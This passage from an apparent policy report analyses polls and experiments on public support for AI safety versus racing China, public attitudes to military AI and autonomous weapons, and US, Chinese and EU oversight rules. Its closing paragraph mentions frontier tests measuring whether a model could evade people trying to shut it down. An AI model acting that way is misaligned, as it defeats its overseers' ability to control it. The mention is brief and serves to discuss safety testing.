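| Politico, September 2026 | Mentions falling behind, in Politico's summary | 48% | 31% |

Fox News mentioned China in its question and Axios Harris didn't, yet the results are nearly the same, so naming a rival evidently doesn't always divide people. But the Fox News question mentioned China only as a reason for speed. Voters could choose care without accepting that the United States would fall behind, and many may have assumed that it could be careful and still win. If Politico's summary reflects the wording of its question, respondents were told that falling behind was a possible result of slowing down.

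The Politico question also differed in asking about a pause, which is a bigger demand than a "careful approach", and in letting respondents say they didn't know. The answers in the Fox News and Axios Harris polls add up to about 100% without a "don't know" group. Among Politico Poll respondents who had an opinion, about 61% preferred a pause. That is still well below 8 in 10, so the undecided account for only part of the difference.

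The AI Policy Institute's wording made caution even easier to choose. Its careful approach involved "preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use" against the United States, so even a respondent who cared only about defeating China had a reason to pick it. In another of its questions, 50% thought the United States should use its lead to keep every country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing, while only 23% wanted to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. This question assumed that the United States had a lead, which supporters of the arms-race argument fear losing. The results therefore show that Americans like caution when it also protects their lead, but not how many would risk the lead for it.

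Polls use the word "stop" for very different proposals, and a temporary stop drew more support than a complete one. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, but 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted to slow down.

Mentioning China may affect some age groups more than others. In the Axios Harris poll, which did not mention a rival, baby boomers were the most cautious generation, with 91% preferring slower progress. In the Fox News survey, which mentioned China, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to choose speed. Pew found that older Americans care most about leading in AI. Older people may be cautious about technology until they hear that a rival is involved. This is only a hypothesis, because the Axios Harris and Fox News polls also differed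 in their samples and dates, and Axios Harris asked about businesses rather than the country. A pollster could test it by mentioning China to a random half of respondents.

### A choice experiment in seven countries

These polls surveyed only Americans. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) put a related choice to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. Their proposals mention no rival and no downside to caution, so the survey measures how much people value safety before hearing about a race and isn't equivalent to the Politico question.

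Lundgren and Tallberg, two Swedish political scientists, used a conjoint experiment. Respondents saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI side by side and picked one. Each proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against harm from AI or technological innovation in AI.
- Those who developed it were either government authorities or technology firms.
- It applied at either the national or the international level.

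The survey software drew the features at random but never made the two proposals in a pair identical. Each respondent compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

Because the features were assigned at random, proposals for safety and proposals for innovation came equally often from governments and from firms, and were equally often national and international. If people picked the safety proposals more often, their purpose must be the reason.

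The choice probability of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents picked. They had to pick one proposal from every pair, so a feature that nobody cared about would have a choice probability of 50%. Across all seven countries, the choice probability was about 12 percentage points higher for safety than for innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%. The gaps for the other two features were only about 3 points each, favouring governments over firms and international over national rules.

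The 12-point gap understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, which pulls the averages towards 50%. When the purposes differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. This preference is clear but much weaker than in the Fox News survey, where 8 in 10 voters chose care. Lundgren and Tallberg's options were both forms of regulation, and "innovation" probably sounds more attractive than rushing ahead, which may explain the difference.

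The table shows the gap in choice probability for each country, in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |
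| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |

Americans preferred safety almost as strongly as Germans and Britons did, so differences in public preferences would do little to explain why an American government might regulate AI less strictly than a European one.

China's result for safety has a p-value of 0.072, so if Chinese respondents were in fact indifferent between safety and innovation, about 7 in 100 such surveys would still show a gap at least this large by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that number is below 5. The size of the gap is more informative than whether it meets this threshold. The margin of error for China is only about 1.4 points, so any preference for safety is probably smaller than 3 points, a fraction of the preference in Britain or Germany.

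India's result is less certain. Few Indians with little education took part, and Lundgren and Tallberg gave some of them up to 17 times the average weight to make the sample representative. This raised the margin of error to about 3 points. Without weights, the preference for safety is significant in both India and China.

More than half of Indian respondents failed an attention check that required them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Careless answers are closer to random, so they make any preference look weaker. Carelessness can't explain the Chinese result, because 69% of Chinese respondents passed, a larger share than in most of the other countries.

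When Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, China had the highest average of the seven countries, 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Chinese respondents also had by far the strongest preference for governments over firms. For many of them, regulation seems to mean state control, whether to prevent harm or to promote innovation. The students at Tsinghua and Peking universities also supported regulation and were enthusiastic about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth because their countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of economic development.

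As in other surveys in China, some respondents may have chosen what they took to be the official position, and rules made by the national government were a politically safe choice. This is less of a concern for the comparison between safety and innovation, since neither option implies criticism of the government. The forced choice also avoids agreement bias, because Chinese respondents had to reject one proposal in each pair, even though they rated every proposal more highly than people elsewhere did.

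China and the United States were the only countries where people did not prefer international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, particularly for warfare, and Americans picked the two about equally often. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where people's preferences also reflect their country's competitive position. This matters for rivalry between blocs because only an agreement between the two leading powers could bind both, and their citizens show the least interest in one. But Americans were indifferent rather than opposed, so a president who signed such an agreement would not obviously be going against public opinion.

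Lundgren and Tallberg measured political ideology by asking about incomes, public ownership and the duties of the state. People on the left and right chose much the same kinds of AI regulation. Their choices depended more on whether they saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly. This suggests that the partisan gap in the American polls reflects a dispute about China or the president more than a general dispute about regulation. But these results combine all seven countries and could hide a stronger effect of ideology in the United States.

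People with a high income, a university education and a professional or managerial job also preferred safety, but by 8.5 points less than people with none of these advantages. They were more supportive of government authority over firms. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison before the survey, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, the people most likely to know officials and run companies are less inclined to put safety first than the general public.

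### Telling people about the race

Before ChatGPT existed, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested whether the arms-race argument changes minds. All of their American respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. Some then read a short news article, which Zhang and Dafoe chose at random from three:

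- One argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- One warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed with two statements. One called for more investment in military AI so that the United States would not fall behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other called for cooperation with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

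On average, people weakly agreed with both the statement supporting investment and the one supporting cooperation. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, meaning that support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other. So most respondents did not treat the two policies as alternatives, even though each statement named a drawback. People can accept the drawbacks of both racing and cooperating if a pollster asks about them one at a time.

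The article in favour of racing had little effect. The article that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and those who read it were more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-off.

That conclusion rests on a single article. The article that quoted Hawking contained the same warning about war but had no clear effect. Perhaps his appeal to common humanity distracted readers from the danger, or readers took Musk more seriously on technology. The result for Musk could also be partly luck, since Zhang and Dafoe tested three articles against two statements and found one notable effect.

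The weak result for the article in favour of racing is also hard to interpret. Even respondents who read no article had just learned that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore shows that an official's call to stay ahead has little further effect once people already believe in the race. It can't show how people would respond if they had not heard of a race. Zhang and Dafoe also did not ask about laws or tests for AI developers, and someone can want to spend more on military AI and still want strict oversight of it.

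America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling project that divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The pollsters then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%, and support for limits fell to 50%.

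This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that the arms-race argument can change opinions, but the design probably exaggerates its effect. There was no control group that answered both questions without hearing about China in between. Some people who are asked again after a warning may guess that the pollster expects a different answer and give it. The sponsor, whose summary presents limits on American AI as a possible benefit to China, also had an interest in finding a shift. The wording also changed, from allowing rapid development to enabling Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible, and the word "Americans" may have won over some people by itself.

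The argument therefore probably shifts answers to this kind of question by less than 14 points, at least in the few minutes after people hear it. Neither survey measured whether the change in opinion lasted. In politics, people hear the argument many times from leaders they trust, which might strengthen its effect, but they also hear replies to it.

Even if the whole shift was real, limits still led by 17 points, down from 47. The Politico Poll, which had a different sponsor and wording, found the same 17-point lead for a pause. So the argument can make caution much less popular and still leave it ahead of speed.

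The New Majority poll also contains evidence against a central assumption of the argument, that people will reject limits if they expect a rival to ignore them. In the poll, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Since 50% still wanted limits after hearing about China, at least 24% must have wanted limits at home even though they did not trust China to keep an agreement.

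None of these experiments tested whether telling Chinese people about American progress would make them want China to regulate less. Zhang and Dafoe wrote that they planned to survey Chinese respondents about cooperation. Chinese respondents might be easier to persuade than Americans, since they showed almost no preference for safety over innovation even without any mention of a rival. But their views on regulation itself might be harder to change, because many of them understand it as control by a state they expect to lead the race.

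## What publics in nine countries accept in military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people in nine countries accept most military uses of AI. They are most reluctant about a weapon that destroys its targets without human intervention. American polls and experiments suggest that even this reluctance weakens when people hear that other countries are building such weapons. Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about spending on military AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked people who should write the rules for AI in warfare, but neither pair asked what armies may do with it.

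### Six uses, rated from 1 to 7

Ipsos questioned 1,000 adults online in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Jungherr and colleagues had preregistered their predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses form a grid that crosses lethality with degree of automation.

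| | AI supports a decision | A human is "in the loop" | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

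The next table gives the average rating of each use.

| Country | Supply routes | Evacuation | Disruption | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
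| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, and only the British rating of the autonomous weapon falls below it. (Jungherr and colleagues put the midpoint at 3.5, which would leave no rating below it.)

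People dislike automation combined with killing, but automation alone doesn't seem to bother them much. The drones that disrupt communications were about as popular as the evacuation software, and in China they were the most popular use. Americans gave nearly the same rating to choosing air-strike targets and suggesting attack options, but rated the autonomous weapon half a point lower.

Each cell of the grid contains only one example, so part of any difference between cells may come from the example itself. Software that recommends evacuation routes, for instance, is probably popular at any level of automation because those routes save lives. The first two columns are also hard to tell apart, because in both the AI informs people who then decide. The survey therefore shows little about an officer who has only a few seconds to approve a strike.

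People's principles were stricter than their ratings. Respondents also rated their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany, yet Germans gave the autonomous weapon an average rating of 4.15. The question described it as a "defence system", which sounds more acceptable than a weapon sent to attack, and some respondents may have pictured it shooting down drones. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may also have raised support for the principle.

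The ratings leave out people who had no opinion. The share who answered "cannot assess" to all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who rated none of the uses were more often morally opposed to lethal autonomy and less convinced that AI is beneficial. If they had given ratings, the French averages in particular would probably have been lower.

### Comparing the countries

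Respondents in China and Taiwan gave the highest ratings and those in Britain the lowest, but ranking the countries by the average of all six ratings would be misleading. Suppose a German and a Taiwanese person are equally favourable to military AI in general, but Germans tend to rate autonomous weapons lower than Taiwanese people do. The German's average would be lower despite the same general attitude.

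Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people with the same underlying attitude give the same ratings in every country. They compared a statistical model that assumes this with one that lets the ratings differ. With all six uses on one scale, the assumption worsened the model's fit by 0.015, more than the 0.010 that researchers usually tolerate. With separate scales for lethal and non-lethal uses, it worsened the fit by 0.009, which is just acceptable. So one can compare national averages on those two scales, but only roughly.

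The three lethal ratings in the table average 5.3 for China, 5.2 for Taiwan, 4.7 for the United States, 4.6 for Germany and 4.3 for Britain. The non-lethal averages are closer together, ranging from 4.9 in Britain to 5.5 in China. Americans are much closer to Europeans than to the Chinese, as they were when Lundgren and Tallberg asked about safety and innovation.

Support varies far more within countries than between them. Differences between countries account for only about 5% of the variation, and nearly half of that disappears after controlling for people's other attitudes, such as how beneficial they think AI is.

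### Which attitudes go with support

Jungherr and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge military AI as a technology, as a moral problem or as a form of military power. The table gives their estimates of how much support changes, in points on the seven-point scale, when one attitude rises by one point and the other attitudes, age, gender and education are held constant. An asterisk marks an estimate that is indistinguishable from zero. Only the analysis of all six uses was preregistered.

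| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous weapon only |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| Hawkishness | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| AI is risky | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Confidence in international rules | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Trust in the United States, China and Russia, combined | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01* | −0.13 |

Belief in AI's benefits is the attitude most strongly associated with support for military AI. The survey measured this belief with questions about economic growth, government planning, communication between parties and voters, and threats to humanity; none concerned war. Someone who scores two points higher on this belief than an otherwise similar person would score about 0.9 points higher on support for military AI. China and Taiwan scored highest on perceived benefits, so Chinese enthusiasm for civilian AI may help explain China's high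 ratings of military AI. However, a general liking for technology could produce both attitudes, so one may not cause the other.

Hawkishness, the readiness to accept military force, comes second. Hawkish respondents agree, for example, that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests.

Moral opposition to lethal autonomy is almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined, but it clearly lowers support for the autonomous weapon. People who object to "killer robots" apparently don't object to software that analyzes satellite images. An army could therefore automate much of its work without offending them, as long as a person still appeared to make the decision to kill.

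The survey measured only opposition on principle, and people have other reasons to dislike these weapons. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorts attitudes by whether a person holds them as a moral conviction and whether they concern the weapon itself or its results. One person may think it wrong for a machine to kill at all, another only if more civilians die. People can also have either kind of concern without moral conviction, because they doubt the technology or whether it would win battles. In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common but that opponents had mixed reasons. Some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all the protection of civilians.

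Opposition based on civilian deaths might not last, because people who hold it could change sides if the weapons proved more accurate than soldiers. Beliefs about accuracy do seem to matter. An experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether they thought the weapons were more error-prone than human-operated ones.

### Why people who fear AI may want armies to have it

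Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who see more risk in AI would support its military use less. They found that these people supported it more, both for the six uses together and for the autonomous weapon. The estimate compares people who see equal benefits in AI and are equally hawkish, so it doesn't mean that people who worry about AI are generally more supportive of military AI than people who are optimistic about it. Still, it is odd that people who fear losing control to AI are more willing to let it fire by itself.

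One interpretation they suggest is strategic necessity, which would be the arms-race argument as held by ordinary citizens. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous, and who expect other states to arm themselves with it, may conclude that their own army needs it too. But the survey did not ask whether people expected rivals to develop military AI. The risks it listed were unemployment, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters and a threat to humanity's existence.

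Other answers in the survey give this interpretation little support. If people supported military AI out of necessity, those who doubt that international rules work should support it most, yet support was higher among those with confidence in the rules. People who distrust a rival should also be more supportive. This was true of distrust of Russia in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but support differed by only about 0.3 points between people who trust Russia completely and those who don't trust it at all. Distrust of China had no clear connection with support in any of the nine countries, even the United States and Taiwan. These estimates for single powers were not preregistered, and because the model controls for hawkishness, they could miss any effect distrust has by making people more hawkish.

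The link between risk and support was also fairly similar across the nine countries. If fear of a rival caused the link, it would probably be stronger in Taiwan and Finland, which have threatening neighbours, than in Spain.

Jungherr and colleagues also consider that people who see risks may simply take AI seriously or know more about it. Another possibility is that some people pick high numbers whatever the question. That habit would produce positive links between support for military AI and perceived benefits, perceived risks and confidence in international rules, and all three links are positive. It could also explain why moral opponents of lethal autonomy were slightly more favourable than others to the non-lethal uses. Ipsos removed the most obvious careless respondents, but its checks would not have caught a mild habit of this kind.

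### Telling people that others have the weapons

In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested strategic necessity directly in an experiment with 2,500 Americans. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Those respondents became more supportive of the weapons.

Fear of an enemy can't easily explain the whole effect, since news about allies also raised support. An ally's weapons don't threaten the United States, but they may make such weapons seem normal or make Americans feel left behind. DiGiuseppe and colleagues also found that competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Apparently, respondents could want both the weapon for their own country and restrictions on it for everyone, much as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents favoured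 both investment and cooperation.

A Gallup poll gives some idea of how large the shift might be. It found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. If other nations developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that the poll covered 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. The headline mentions China, but Gallup's description of the question mentions only other nations.

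Total support rose by 14 points, the same shift that America's New Majority Project found in support for rapid AI development after its pollsters mentioned China. Asking people a second time probably exaggerated the shift in both polls. Unlike in the New Majority poll, the side favouring caution lost its lead in Gallup's.

Support for "developing" a weapon may also not extend to using it. In an American poll by ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted research without deployment. Yet 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend itself against enemies who might use them. Many people who are persuaded by a rival's progress may want their country to research such weapons without deploying them.

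Researchers have disputed for a decade what such results prove. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), recalled her 2013 survey, which found that a majority of Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, defended an experiment in which support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Carpenter objected that his wording had primed people to approve. Her objection is fair if the aim is to learn what people think unprompted, but it has less force if the aim is to learn how they react to a government that cites a rival, because the government is priming them too.

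Outside the United States, the evidence on rivalry is thinner. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the enemy and the information about targeting risks. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Information about the risks affected people similarly in all four countries, and Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. But the experiment didn't vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons, so it can't show whether Chinese people would respond to American progress as Americans respond to foreign progress.

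Americans still back a ban when pollsters present it as a treaty. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the United States to work towards an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, after receiving a briefing and arguments on both sides. A rival's progress may therefore weaken support for restraint by one country but not for restraint by all.

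### Publics at war and the link to policy

Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukraine or any other country in an active war. The countries they left out include Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, several of which are important in military AI. An older Ipsos survey suggests that some of these publics might be more permissive. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 61% opposed using such weapons in war and 22% supported it, but Indians supported it by 50% to 37% and Israelis were evenly divided. Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigns for a ban, dates the survey to 2018.

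In that survey, 60% of Chinese respondents were opposed, which seems hard to reconcile with an average rating of 4.98 in 2026. Opinion may have changed, but the question also changed. In 2018 Ipsos described weapons that choose and attack targets independently, whereas in 2026 it described a defence system. Neither survey followed the same people over time.

Jungherr and colleagues did not study how governments, armies or companies respond to public opinion. Voters' dislike of fully autonomous weapons can restrain a government only if officials learn of the weapons' use and expect consequences for ignoring that dislike. The military questions covered what people found appropriate, not whether they would vote against a government that did otherwise.

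## What national AI strategies say about competition and oversight

The US government calls AI a race it has to win, while the Chinese government tells foreign readers that AI is a public good that countries should develop together. Both promise that AI will be safe, but most of the documents containing these promises are statements of intent that do not bind companies. How much human oversight a country requires depends on the duties an authority can enforce, and these are often in a different document from the national strategy.

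A strategy or action plan sets out what a government wants its officials to do. An American executive order is stronger, because federal agencies must obey it, but it usually puts no duties on private companies. A law can do that, and it can also let an authority fine a company or take its product off the market. Four questions make the documents comparable:

- What is the goal?
- Does the government name a rival?
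- What human oversight must there be, and who enforces it?
- What does the government want from international rules?

### Goals and rivals

In January 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan appeared that July as *Winning the Race*. The official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, begins with the claim that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In a preface quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

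One reason for wanting to lead in AI is to set the rules. The White House's *AI Action Plan*, a shorter web page on the same policy, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". The administration therefore expects the winner to regulate, or at least to decide what others build on.

The US documents mostly refer to "adversaries" and "competitors". The *2025 AI Action Plan*, reproduced in full by the policy archive AGORA (2025), names China mainly in passages on Chinese models and on Chinese influence in international bodies. Most readers have understood the adversary to be China. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the plan's aim as supremacy "in the race with China".

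Trump made the arms-race argument most directly in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He was objecting to state AI laws, which he told the attorney general to challenge in court. He also gave three reasons that have nothing to do with foreign rivals and could have supported much the same order on their own: fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups, some state laws supposedly force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and some reach beyond the state's borders.

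China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, a few days after the American plan, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The English text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), names no rival. It describes AI as an "international public good" and calls for "global solidarity". The Chinese government also wants countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which sounds like a complaint, presumably mainly about American controls on exports of advanced chips.

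This plan is for foreign readers, and the government's domestic policy documents differ in emphasis. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Two months later the Communist Party published its recommendations for the five-year plan covering 2026 to 2030. They call for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications and to take extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

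China is competing too, but its published targets are mostly about using AI. None is a deadline for overtaking American laboratories or building superintelligence. This fits Rendall and colleagues' doubts about whether China is in that race at all, though a government might not publish such a target if it had one.

The European Union's main document is a law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 1 gives its purpose as improving the EU's internal market and promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act names no rival, but the European Commission has also published plans to make Europe more competitive. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims to make Europe a leader in AI, partly by building large computing centres that the Commission calls gigafactories. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 urges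 companies and public bodies to consider AI first when they have a problem to solve.

### What American developers must do

The US Action Plan says more about human oversight than its title suggests. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control, and robustness against attack. It also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

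The paper justifies the research on military grounds, arguing that an army can't rely on a system whose behaviour it can't predict, so better understanding would let the United States use AI more fully in defence. Here the wish to win is a reason to improve people's ability to oversee AI, but only for the kinds of oversight that make a system more useful. A commander benefits from understanding a targeting program, but may see less benefit in a civilian inspector who can forbid its use.

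All of this appears under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". CAISI is to evaluate models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but nothing in the plan obliges a developer to submit a model. The plan is stricter on biosecurity. It recommends requiring institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify customers, and it calls for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

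The deregulatory parts are more concrete. The White House's science office was to ask businesses which federal rules hinder AI, and all agencies were to identify and then revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" it. The administration would also review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, had begun under Joe Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

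In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explicitly asked Congress for legislation, which earlier White House documents had not done, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. The framework recommends that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and to plan for any concerns about them. It also asks Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing ones, as quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026).

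The administration came closest to testing models before release with an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up this procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or support cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
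2. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the order as a sharp change, and in one respect it was. The administration had dismissed Biden's AI order as the start of "an onerous regulatory regime", but now it wanted to examine models before the public could use them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), attributes the change to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The White House was apparently responding to the abilities of the models themselves, which are mostly American.

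But a developer can decline to take part, and the order doesn't allow officials to delay the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous. Trump also ruled out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Google and Microsoft had already agreed a month earlier to give the government access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Outsiders will also find it hard to judge the results. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government may be able to widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

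The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire. It has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would still be subject to older laws. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and can demand documents and testimony. It can punish a company for lying about its safety tests, but it would find it much harder to punish a company that ran no tests and didn't claim to have run any.

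The US federal government requires its agencies to supervise their AI in ways it doesn't require of the companies that build it. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to apply minimum safeguards when they use AI for decisions with serious effects on people, such as access to benefits. The safeguards include testing, monitoring and human oversight, although agencies can grant waivers.

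The Action Plan's other rule is political: the government should buy large language models only from developers who make them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order to that effect the same month, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among his achievements. The rule limits only what the government buys, so a company can keep a model that officials dislike. But federal contracts are valuable, and officials will have to decide what counts as bias. The administration made political neutrality a condition of selling to the government nearly a year before it set up even a voluntary test of whether frontier models could help hackers.

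Congress may change this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by a Republican and a Democrat, would set federal rules for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

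### What Chinese developers must do

The safety passages in China's Global AI Governance Action Plan are as weak as the American ones. The plan says "we need to" conduct timely risk assessments, build a system for testing AI, "explore" different levels of management for different levels of risk, and make AI services traceable. It sets no deadlines or penalties and names no enforcer. It repeatedly mentions "controllability" without saying who should be in control. The two July 2025 plans alone give little reason to think that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

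China's enforceable duties are in its regulations. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can demand changes to a service or stop it, and no American federal agency has comparable power over a chatbot.

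Under a 2024 technical standard, companies preparing for the assessments should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 risks in five groups, which range from violating socialist values to discrimination and infringing other people's rights. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Companies also need a set of questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.

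These tests measure what a model says, whereas a test of frontier safety would measure what it can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network by itself, help an amateur make a pathogen or evade the people trying to shut it down. A model that avoids forbidden politics could pass the Chinese test without anyone having measured how well it hacks. The 2023 measures also don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could use a very capable model internally without any assessment under them.

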